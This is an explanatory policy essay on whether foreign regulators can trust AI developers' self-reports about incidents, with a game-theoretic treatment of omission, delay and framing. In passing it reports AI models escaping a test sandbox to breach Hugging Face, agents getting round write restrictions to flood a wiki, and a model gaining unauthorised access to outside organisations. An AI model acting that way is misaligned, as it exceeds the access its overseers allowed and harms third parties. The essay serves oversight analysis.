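# How far foreign governments and international bodies can trust what AI developers report about themselves

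## What AI developers report abroad and what makes a report credible

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the leading ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their headquarters in the United States. People use their models nearly everywhere, so governments elsewhere also want to know what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and what has gone wrong. Almost all of that information originates inside the companies. A self-report is any information a company provides about its own models, conduct or incidents, whether or not a law requires it. The receiving authority is the foreign agency or international body that gets the report. The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters and main assets.

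One such report concerns an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they got out of the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI disclosed the events both publicly and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

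Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) records that the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists what a report includes: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and its advice to the authorities, and eventually a root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring. The company must describe the evidence it holds but does not have to attach it. It keeps the logs of what the models did unless the office asks for them, and the report need only be accurate "to the best of the provider's knowledge".

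In late August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's own review found it had seen models escaping their sandbox (the sealed-off test environment) in late May and had let the evaluation run. Hugging Face could see what reached its own servers in July, but only OpenAI could see the logs of what had happened inside its sandbox in May.

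The same holds for most of what a regulator would want to know. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list what developers could tell governments: current and planned training runs, the results of internal safety tests, near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities, and failures of a company's own safety procedures. They describe an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the description comes partly from the developers' side.

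### The channels and their legal force

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so falls under extra duties, if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It may argue in the same notice that the model poses no such risk. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out another way, the Commission may itself designate the model as posing systemic risk.

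Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers, meaning companies that put a model on the market, to document how they trained and tested it and what the evaluations found. They must keep this documentation current, but must give it to the AI Office only on request. For systemic-risk models, Article 55 also requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 91 lets the Commission demand any of this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A company may have its lawyers write the answer, but it remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading, and can be fined.

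These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year the AI Office relied on what companies sent and on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes as "a first tool of choice". By mid-October 2026 the office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

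Companies may sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) stresses that they may also prove compliance by other means. Signatories must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, the report covers the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and mitigated systemic risk. Signatories must also hand over their general safety framework unredacted. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, and Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, in more detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says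 that adhering to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

Outside the EU, the main reporting channels are voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and no British statute requires a company to give it access. It learns a lot about how a model behaves from its own tests, but it has no right to see the company's incident records. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for handling severe risks and to be open about how they apply them, except for sensitive detail. They are meant to share that detail with "trusted actors", but the only ones named in the text are the companies' home governments and bodies those governments appoint.

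| Channel | Recipient | Content | Trigger | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | European Commission | Proof that the model meets the systemic-risk threshold | Crossing the threshold, or knowing it will happen | Compulsory |
| Article 53 documentation | AI Office, national authorities | Training, testing, evaluation results | A request | Compulsory |
| Article 55 incident report | AI Office, national authorities where appropriate | Serious incident and corrective measures | A serious incident | Compulsory |
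| Article 91 answer | European Commission | Whatever the request specifies | A formal request | Compulsory |
| Model Report under the Code | AI Office | Model characteristics, risk assessment, mitigations | Before market release | Binding on signatories only as a way to show compliance |
| Testing agreement | UK AI Security Institute | Access to a model | Agreement with the developer | Voluntary |
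| Seoul commitments | The public; trusted actors for sensitive detail | Safety framework and its application | Signature | Voluntary |

OpenAI's report to Brussels went through a channel described as compulsory, but it may have been closer to a voluntary act. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, and DLA Piper (2025) quotes the list: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack is not itself on the list, though the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before market release, and the Hugging Face breach came out of an internal test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test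 over lab incidents* (2026) leaves open whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing, but the Code's signatories accept that risk management covers development before release. Herbosch considers this incident reportable but doubts that the next one will be.

At home, US developers answer mainly to the states. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents to the same office. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure on frontier developers. California's threshold for reporting an incident depends largely on death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that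 California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below this threshold. So OpenAI notified a foreign authority of an incident that its home state could not require it to report.

### Omission, delay and framing

A self-report can mislead by leaving out a relevant fact, even if every sentence in it is true. After an incident known as "RubyGems" (the package registry of the Ruby programming language), a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), which obtained the confirmation, adds that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before a company must report it. Whether or not OpenAI broke a rule, the incident was missing from the formal reporting channel.

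A developer can delay reporting an incident. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, took over a dormant German-language wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says the agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it, and that they got round the restrictions and posted about 18,000 messages. The public heard about the incident in September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and had kept the matter hidden while it dealt with Hugging Face.

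The same episode is an example of framing, which means reporting a fact under a label or with an emphasis that makes it seem less serious. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment (a model doing something other than what its developers intend) similar to others it had already shared, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. The Next Web accepts that the distinction is real, because the breach harmed a third party and the wiki looked to the company like a research finding. But the label matters because the Code sets deadlines for security breaches and for serious harm, and misalignment that causes neither doesn't clearly fit any category. The result is the same whether a company sincerely classifies an event as a research finding or does so to avoid a report, and an outsider has trouble telling which happened.

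### Correctness and completeness

An authority that receives a report has to check whether its statements are true (correctness) and whether the company has reported everything it should have (completeness).

OpenAI's statement that it first saw models escaping in late May raises a question of correctness. An official who doubted the date would know to ask for the sandbox logs for April and May, though the company might refuse or doctor them. The RubyGems case raises a question of completeness. By 7 September the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, as its spokesperson told The Brussels Times. An official could have confirmed every line of that report without learning whether there was another incident to ask about.

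This is why completeness is much harder to check than accuracy. A developer's reports can all be accurate and still leave out most of its incidents. An official can test a report's accuracy by comparing its dates and claims with other records, but if a report is missing, the official has to search for an event without knowing when it happened, what kind of event it was or whether there was one at all.

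Honest companies can leave the same gap. The Code's deadlines run from the moment a provider becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly has less to report than one that monitors them well, and their reports may make both look better than they are. The Code also warns that the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices a serious incident, so it requires signatories to keep records beforehand.

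When a developer fails to report an incident, someone else usually reveals it. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had breached, and disclosures by the AI firms themselves. The EU system makes some use of outside sources. Signatories of the Code must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving their models, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises, and must give outsiders a way to report them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the AI Office's own channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on a provider's model. According to The Next Web, the unit that must follow up on all this information had 36 people when the enforcement powers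 took effect.

### A test of credibility

An authority that cannot see the evidence behind a report needs another way to decide how much weight to give it. From here on, a report counts as credible to the extent that making the same report would have been damaging or impossible for a company with something to hide. The idea comes from the economics of signalling, in which a statement is informative only if some of the people who might want to make it would be unable to, or would lose too much by doing so.

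How much a clean report should reassure an authority depends on how hard it would be for a company concealing an incident to file the same report. Suppose an authority initially thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a company is concealing a serious incident, and the company then files a clean report. An honest company would certainly file one. If a concealing company would too, the chance remains one in five. If checks and penalties mean that a concealing company would manage it only one time in ten, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about one in forty.

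OpenAI's admission about May does fairly well on this test, because a company bent on hiding its mistakes would have left it out. It would do better if OpenAI had made it unprompted. By early September fifteen US states had demanded that evidence about the breach be preserved, and a company gives up less by volunteering a fact it expects to come out anyway. An Article 52 notice also does well, since the company that sends it takes on extra duties, though the absence of a notice proves little. Spokespeople's assurances do badly. OpenAI said its legal team had not discouraged an investigation of the wiki incident, which may be true, but a company whose lawyers had discouraged one could have said the same.

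Similarly, a Model Report's conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable does not show that the company assessed them carefully. Signatories to the Code are supposed to mitigate and reassess when the risks are not acceptable, so any company ready to release a model, careful or careless, will have concluded that they are. The report is therefore credible only to the extent that it contains evidence a careless company could not have produced.

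The test measures what an authority can infer, so an honest company can fail it. If the authority cannot check reports, a developer that had no incidents sends it the same blank record as a developer that concealed several. Honest developers therefore have their own reason to want checks.

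## When a firm gains from omitting, delaying or framing

In the early 1980s economists worked out when a firm would voluntarily reveal bad news about itself. If a firm can prove what it claims, and its audience treats silence as bad news, then it gains nothing by hiding, and every firm but the worst discloses. Economists call this unravelling. It rarely happens in full, and the ways it fails explain much of what a company can gain from a selective, late or carefully worded report.

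### How silence gives a company away

Suppose AI models come in four equally common safety grades, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each company knows its own model's grade. It can prove the grade to an authority with test logs or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Every company wants the authority to believe its model is safe, because the authority will then leave the company alone.

If every company stays silent, the authority can only assume the average grade, 2.5. Companies with a 3 or a 4 do better by proving their grades, so they disclose them. The silent companies are now the 1s and 2s, whose average is 1.5, so the 2s disclose their grades as well. Only the 1s stay silent, so the authority can work out every company's grade without requiring any of them to disclose it.

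*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that the argument holds even for a monopolist with no rivals to expose it. In Grossman's example, a buyer who reads "at least six apples" on a closed box should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Grossman used the result to argue that where unravelling works, a law against lying is enough and a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary.

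Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, and gave a firm and its regulator as one example. He acknowledged that the result assumes the recipient can verify each fact, and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". The theory therefore depends on an authority being able to check completeness, which is what foreign authorities find hardest to do.

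Incident reports also prevent unravelling from starting. It depends on the best company first proving how good it is, but the best company is the one that had no incidents, and an empty record doesn't prove there were none.

### Where the argument breaks down

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. The model that grew out of this work depends on investors not knowing whether the manager has the information.

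Suppose, in the four-grade example, that four in five companies have tested their models and that an untested company cannot prove it has no result. The untested fifth would average 2.5 if tested, and another fifth have tested and found a 1. If both groups stay silent, the silent companies average 1.75, so a company with a 1 gains by hiding its grade, while a company with a 2 still prefers to disclose. If only half the companies have tested, those with a 2 hide their grades too, and the silent companies average about 2.2.

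This harms honest companies whose models are untested. In the first case, the authority treats these companies as a 1.75, although their models are no worse than anyone else's.

A company can conceal a bad test result by letting outsiders assume the test was inconclusive, as easily as by letting them assume it was never run. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result keeps quiet and buyers assume the test was inconclusive. The EU AI Act's documentation duty helps somewhat, since a provider that must record its evaluations can hardly claim to have no results. The duty helps much less with incidents, because outsiders don't know how many a company has noticed.

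Disclosure can also be expensive. Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, trace this line of work to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). The cost may come from producing and verifying the evidence, or from what competitors learn from it. Suppose proving a grade costs a company as much as losing 1.2 grades in the authority's eyes. If companies with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, silence is worth 1.5, the average of the two. A company with a 2 would net only 0.8 by disclosing, so it stays silent, while a company with a 3 would net 1.8, so it discloses. The authority can no longer assume that a silent company has the worst grade, because some have a 2 and find disclosure too expensive.

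Even where none of these obstacles exists, the recipient has to be suspicious enough of missing information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of this. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully to a receiver or send a blank. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. By the unravelling argument, the receiver should take a blank to mean 1.

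In practice, senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a number was withheld. The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and those who expected high guesses withheld more, so they were hiding low numbers deliberately.

Receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", which is worrying for regulators. Players who learn the hidden number after each guess can correct their next one. Officials are presumably warier than people playing for small sums in a laboratory, but if they trust a blank incident record, they may never find out what was missing, so they have less chance to learn from their errors.

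### Claims that nobody can check

All of this assumes that companies can prove what they say. If they can't, and a false statement carries no penalty, economists call the message cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry some information, but only in coarse categories. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more informative it can be.

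In a simple example, an incident's severity is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The authority wants its response to match the severity. The company wants a response 0.1 milder, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants. Under these conditions, the company's reports can convey at most two levels of severity. The company calls an incident "minor" if its severity is below 0.7 and "serious" if it is above. The authority answers the first label with a response of 0.35 and the second with 0.85. At exactly 0.7, the company wants a response of 0.6, midway between the two, so it doesn't care which label it uses.

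More than two thirds of all incidents are therefore "minor". If the company wanted a response milder by 0.25 or more, it would call every incident minor, and the authority would learn nothing from the label. The authority is not fooled in either case, because it knows how the company uses its labels, but it cannot tell an incident of 0.1 from one of 0.6.

Grossman suggested that sellers can offer a warranty when outsiders can't verify a product's quality but can see whether it breaks down. Buyers then treat anything short of a full warranty as a sign of low quality. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for harm instead of trying to prove that its model is safe. But the promise is useful to a foreign government only if that government can make the company pay.

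### What silence costs

Unravelling gives a company little reason to report an incident, so the authority needs a penalty for concealment. An example with invented figures shows how large the penalty and the risk of detection have to be.

Suppose a company has had an incident. Reporting it costs R = €40m in lost customers, staff time and closer supervision. If the company conceals it and the truth comes out, it bears the same €40m cost and is fined F = €300m. The detection probability p is the chance that the truth comes out, and the collection rate c is the share of the fine that the authority can expect to collect.

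Silence therefore costs p(R + cF) on average, and a company that cares only about money reports if this is more than R. That is the case when

p > R / (R + cF).

| Collection rate (c) | Cost if the truth comes out | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €340m | about 12% |
| 0.5 | €190m | about 21% |
| 0.1 | €70m | about 57% |
| 0 | €40m | 100% |

Suppose the chance of detection is 15%. If the authority can collect the whole fine, silence costs the company €51m on average, so it reports. If the authority can expect to collect only half, silence costs €28.5m and the company does not report. The authority could make up for this by doubling the fine to €600m. But if it can collect nothing, no fine is large enough to make the company report, and no chance of detection below 100% is high enough. The company may as well wait, since at worst it bears the cost of reporting later.

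A vague law lowers the expected fine, just as a low collection rate does. It was unclear, for example, whether OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident. If a company's lawyers see a 50% chance that the authority could fine it for staying silent, the expected fine halves and the threshold rises from 12% to 21%, even if fines are always collected in full.

The formula leaves out several factors. A company that conceals an incident risks its reputation and must deal with the same officials again over its next model. Its employees may refuse to keep the secret, which raises p. The authority may also be able to keep the company's future models off the market without having to collect anything. If losing market access would cost the company €100m, the threshold at a collection rate of zero falls from 100% to 40/140, or about 29%. Most of these omissions make the formula too pessimistic, although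 a company that fears for its reputation may also put a higher figure on R.

There is some evidence that such motives matter. Smith notes that managers often volunteer bad news about earnings, and cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) that standard voluntary-disclosure models cannot explain how often they do so. Smith suggests this may be because managers want a reputation for candour, because they fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news, and because disclosure can affect later sales. But these managers answer mostly to their own investors and courts, and a foreign agency may have less power over them.

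Not every omission is calculated in this way. Legal privilege protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers, and a company that shares its lawyers' findings with a foreign agency may lose that protection in a lawsuit at home. An honest company may leave the findings out for that reason alone. But a dishonest company can give the same reason, just as a company with a bad test result can pass for one that never ran the test.

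### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

An authority can encourage self-reporting by reducing the penalty for those who report, instead of raising the expected penalty for silence. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction should be. In their model, someone who has caused harm can report it and pay a sanction r, or stay silent and pay a larger sanction s with probability p. Offenders report if r is no more than ps. If the chance of detection is one in ten and the sanction for those who stay silent is €300m, the authority should charge those who report themselves €30m, or very slightly less.

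A discount at that level doesn't encourage more harm, because the offender's expected penalty is €30m whether or not it reports. The authority saves the cost of investigating companies that report themselves, and offenders who dislike risk can swap an uncertain penalty for a certain one. A bigger discount would weaken deterrence, because a company could cause harm, report it and pay less than €30m.

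In the running example, suppose €20m of the €40m is a penalty for the incident itself, which the authority waives only for companies that report. With full collection, reporting now costs €20m while discovery still costs €340m, so the threshold falls from 12% to about 6%. The other €20m comes from losses such as lost customers, which no authority can waive.

Leniency gives a company no reason to report an incident if the authority cannot collect the penalty. The company was never going to pay the €20m, so it gains nothing when the authority waives it. The authority should also reduce the penalty only for the incident that the company has reported. If reporting a small incident spared the company further investigation, it could use that report to keep a large one hidden.

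### Why companies wait

A company that has decided to report must also choose when, knowing that it can disclose later but cannot take back a disclosure. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, modelled this choice as an option, which has value while it stays open. Investors in their model don't know whether a manager has learned anything yet, so a manager with bad news can pass for one who has no news. Even a manager with fairly good news may hold it back if public news about the market is coming, since that news might raise the share price further.

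A manager who is withholding bad news discloses it at once if the public news is bad enough, because the firm's own news now compares well with what investors expect. So bad announcements tend to come in clusters. An AI developer might similarly hold back a moderate incident until a competitor has a worse one. Kwon, in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, points out that this can reveal that a company was withholding information. If outsiders discover bad news and the managers then produce information showing that things are less bad than feared, the managers probably had that information already. But a company that began to investigate only after the outsiders did would look the same.

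*Not Only What But also When* predicts that managers who care more about the short-term share price, for example because they are about to issue shares or debt, will be quicker to volunteer news good enough to raise it. But a developer that is about to raise money has a strong reason to withhold news of an incident until it has the money.

A developer that delays a report often gains most from having time to fix the fault. Suppose the company can repair it in a month, and that a report saying "found and fixed" would cost €25m instead of €40m. There is a 3% chance that someone else reveals the incident in the meantime, in which case the company pays the full €340m. Waiting then costs 0.97 × 25 + 0.03 × 340, or about €34.5m, which is less than the €40m it costs to report now. The company waits, even if the eventual chance of detection is far above 12% and it would never conceal the incident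 for good. A fine for concealment alone won't prevent this delay. The authority would also have to fine late reporting, in this case by about €6m.

A month's delay may be entirely justified. A report on an unpatched flaw can tell an attacker how to exploit it, and the more agencies hold a copy, the more places it can leak from. In the first days, a company may also not know what happened, and it risks having to retract what it says. An authority can remove some of these reasons for waiting by accepting a short first notice without technical detail and asking for the rest later. A company that won't send even that notice has a weaker case for delay.

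### Why framing is safer than lying

A single log file may be enough to disprove a lie, such as a company's claim that it first saw a problem in June when its logs show the problem in May. If the company instead calls the problem a research finding, the authority has to argue about what the words mean. The Commission can fine companies for misleading answers as well as incorrect ones, but it is harder to show that a label is misleading than that a date is wrong.

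Selection works in much the same way. In Milgrom's model, the recipient can take in only some of the available evidence, so the sender reports the most favourable pieces, all of them true. If a developer has run 20 safety evaluations, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and an office has time to study only five, the best five will average about 86, although all 20 average 50. The recipient in Milgrom's model allows for this and assumes that the other 15 are no better than the weakest of the five. An overworked official who takes the five as typical will overestimate the average by about 36 points.

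The milder word can also end up in a report without anyone deciding to mislead. When a model gets round its restrictions, engineers who study misalignment may well see it as another example of misalignment, while a security team would call it a breach. Both descriptions may be reasonable in the first days of an incident, and the company can get the milder one just by letting the engineers write the report.

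An authority could protect itself as Grossman's apple buyer does, by reading every label as the worst event that label could truthfully describe. But it would then treat an honest company's routine report of misalignment as a possible breach, and the company would have less reason to send another report.

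## Why foreign authorities are told less than home governments

A company that reports candidly to its own government may still tell a foreign one very little. Sometimes it has less to lose by staying silent abroad, and sometimes its home government forbids it to report what it otherwise would. A foreign official who receives nothing may not know which reason applies. The difference matters because a bigger fine might persuade a company that chose to stay silent, but it won't lift another state's ban.

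A 2026 dispute over access to an Anthropic model involved both. An authority that can run a model produces its own evidence, so access isn't a self-report. But a company decides who gets access much as it decides who gets a report, and in this case the public could see which governments had to wait.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not release to the public because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. It gave about 50 organisations access to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic had reportedly warned US officials about the model in March. By 19 April, Axios had reported that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government networks, was using it.

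In Europe, only the UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly by mid-May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic but had no access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided the question, so it may have pressed less formally than accounts of repeated requests suggest. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It reportedly cited the short notice, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

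Anthropic's broader reason for restricting Mythos was that attackers could use it. That explains why the list of recipients was short, but not why a British agency was on it and an EU one wasn't.

OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the Commission praised OpenAI's "transparency" and called it "ideal" to get Mythos as well. OpenAI gave up little compared with the goodwill it could win by making the offer while a competitor was refusing. This kind of competition can put a developer at a disadvantage for withholding information, even when no law requires disclosure.

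On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved partners and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later, the US government barred anyone who was not a US national from using either model, wherever they were, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. The Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Some American users regained access to Mythos 5 first, Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported on 27 June. The government lifted the restrictions three days later.

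The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). By then, selected partners had been using Mythos 5 for three months (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). Anthropic had also released version 5.1 on 1 September, but ENISA did not have it (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Version 5.2 followed in November.

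It is unclear whether the Commission's new powers led to the access. Regnier had said in May that the Commission would "ensure" access once it had them, if it needed to, and BDM places the testing under Article 55 of the AI Act. But Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the model went to ENISA, not the AI Office, which supervises Anthropic under the Act. The end of the US restrictions could also explain the timing.

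The British case is harder to explain by leverage alone. The UK institute had no statutory right to test anything, yet it had access to Mythos months before the EU did. Anthropic may have had more trust in the institute's technical staff and security, or may have cared about Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States. Anthropic refused a request in April from a member of a Chinese think tank. Foreign governments clearly aren't all treated alike, and having a law is only one of the things that helps them get earlier access.

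### What companies choose to withhold

Leverage still matters a good deal. In March 2026, when the EU AI Office could not yet fine anyone, one of its officials complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, even a dataset summary that the law already required, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

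In the running example, at a 15% chance of detection, the company reports to an authority that can collect the whole fine but not to one that can expect to collect only half. A home government and a foreign one with identical laws can therefore get different reports. Detection may also be less likely abroad, since most of the company's staff, and the former staff who might talk, live in the home country. If the chance abroad were 8%, the expected cost of silence would be about €27m even with full collection, less than the €40m cost of reporting.

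A company may also worry about leaks. If each agency holding a sensitive report had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the risk of a leak would rise from 1% with one recipient to about 25% with the Commission and all 27 member states. When Politico asked how the Commission would secure a model like Mythos, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. The concern was reasonable, although companies leak too. Unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, helped by details from another company's data breach.

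Trade secrets raise a similar worry, particularly if the foreign country has a developer of its own that would like to see how a competitor tests or trains its models. The AI Act binds officials to confidentiality, which protects better against deliberate disclosure than against hacking.

The risk of lawsuits at home may also make a company more cautious about what it reports abroad. In US civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant documents that the other holds, including copies of what it sent to a foreign regulator. Reports to the home government sometimes have better protection. For example, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 stops litigants from using the reports it requires as evidence. A report to EU regulators has no comparable statutory protection in an American court.

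The European Commission already lets companies confess to a cartel orally, so that they create no document for American plaintiffs to demand. An authority could accept a first notice of an AI incident orally too.

Political pressure is the hardest of these causes to measure. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations the administration considered unfair to American companies. A company that expects its government to fight a fine has less reason to fear one. In the running example, this means a lower collection rate. The company may also hesitate to volunteer evidence for a case its government is contesting. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the EU's Code of Practice after the memorandum, so the pressure has not stopped American developers from cooperating.

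### Talking to two governments at once

A company can also give different accounts to different governments. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when a sender would tell two listeners different things, and when speaking to both in public would keep it honest. The sender knows a fact that neither listener can check. Each listener acts on what it believes, and the sender cares about both responses.

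Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its model that could be serious or minor. If the flaw is serious, the home agency would help fix it, while the foreign regulator would restrict the model. The invented figures below show what the developer gains or loses by reporting the flaw's severity truthfully rather than misreporting it, assuming the agency or regulator believes what it is told.

| Listener | Gain from the truth if the flaw is serious | Gain from the truth if the flaw is minor |
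|---|---|---|
| Home agency, in private | €30m | €10m |
| Foreign regulator, in private | −€20m | €20m |
| Both, in public | €10m | €30m |

In private, the company tells its home agency the truth but tells the foreign regulator that every flaw is minor, so the foreign regulator learns nothing from the label. In public, the company has to give both the same label, and it does better by telling the truth whether the flaw is minor or serious. The foreign regulator can believe the public statement because the company would lose more by misleading its own government than it would gain abroad. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

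Suppose instead that the foreign regulator's restrictions would cost €50m. A truthful public statement about a serious flaw would then leave the company €20m worse off. The company would therefore call every flaw minor in public, and even the home agency would learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. The home agency would do better to hear about the flaw in private, which would leave out the foreign regulator even though neither government intended that.

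Public statements can also be credible when neither audience would believe a private one. A developer may want customers to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless. Suppose that honesty about a powerful model gains it €30m with customers and loses it €20m with regulators, while honesty about a weak model gains it €30m with regulators and loses it €20m with customers. In private, it would exaggerate to customers and play the model down to regulators. A public statement reaches both audiences, so honesty gains it a net €10m with either model. A foreign authority therefore has some reason to trust a public claim about capabilities over a private assurance that contradicts it.

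This reasoning assumes that the company cannot privately say something different afterwards and that governments cannot check its claims. A home agency that tests the model itself relies less on what the company tells it. If two governments compare the reports they receive, a private report starts to work like a public one.

### What home governments block

In mid-June, the developer of Mythos 5 could not have given Brussels access to the model, whatever its incentives, because a US government order forbade it. The order covered use of the models, not incident reports. But US export rules can also cover technical information, and can treat showing it to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States. A company might therefore need a licence to send a foreign regulator a detailed account of how a controlled model works.

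*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI report, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across the EU and UK mainly to regulation, above all data protection law.

The pattern seems to have changed in 2026. In the first five months of the year, the four companies withheld no publicly released model from the EU or UK, but they limited several powerful models to selected organisations, and the June export controls followed. The GovAI report concludes that US national security concerns "may pose the greater barrier" to European access. The caution is warranted because the restrictions on Mythos and Fable lasted less than three weeks and the data cover commercial releases,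 not what companies tell governments. But if the report is right, softening the AI Act would do little to give European officials better information about the models that worry them most.

Classification can stop a report more completely than export controls can. Once a home government classifies a finding, employees who tell a foreign agency about it may face prosecution. The government may still share the finding with chosen allies, but it then decides what to tell them, and the company may not know what they were told.

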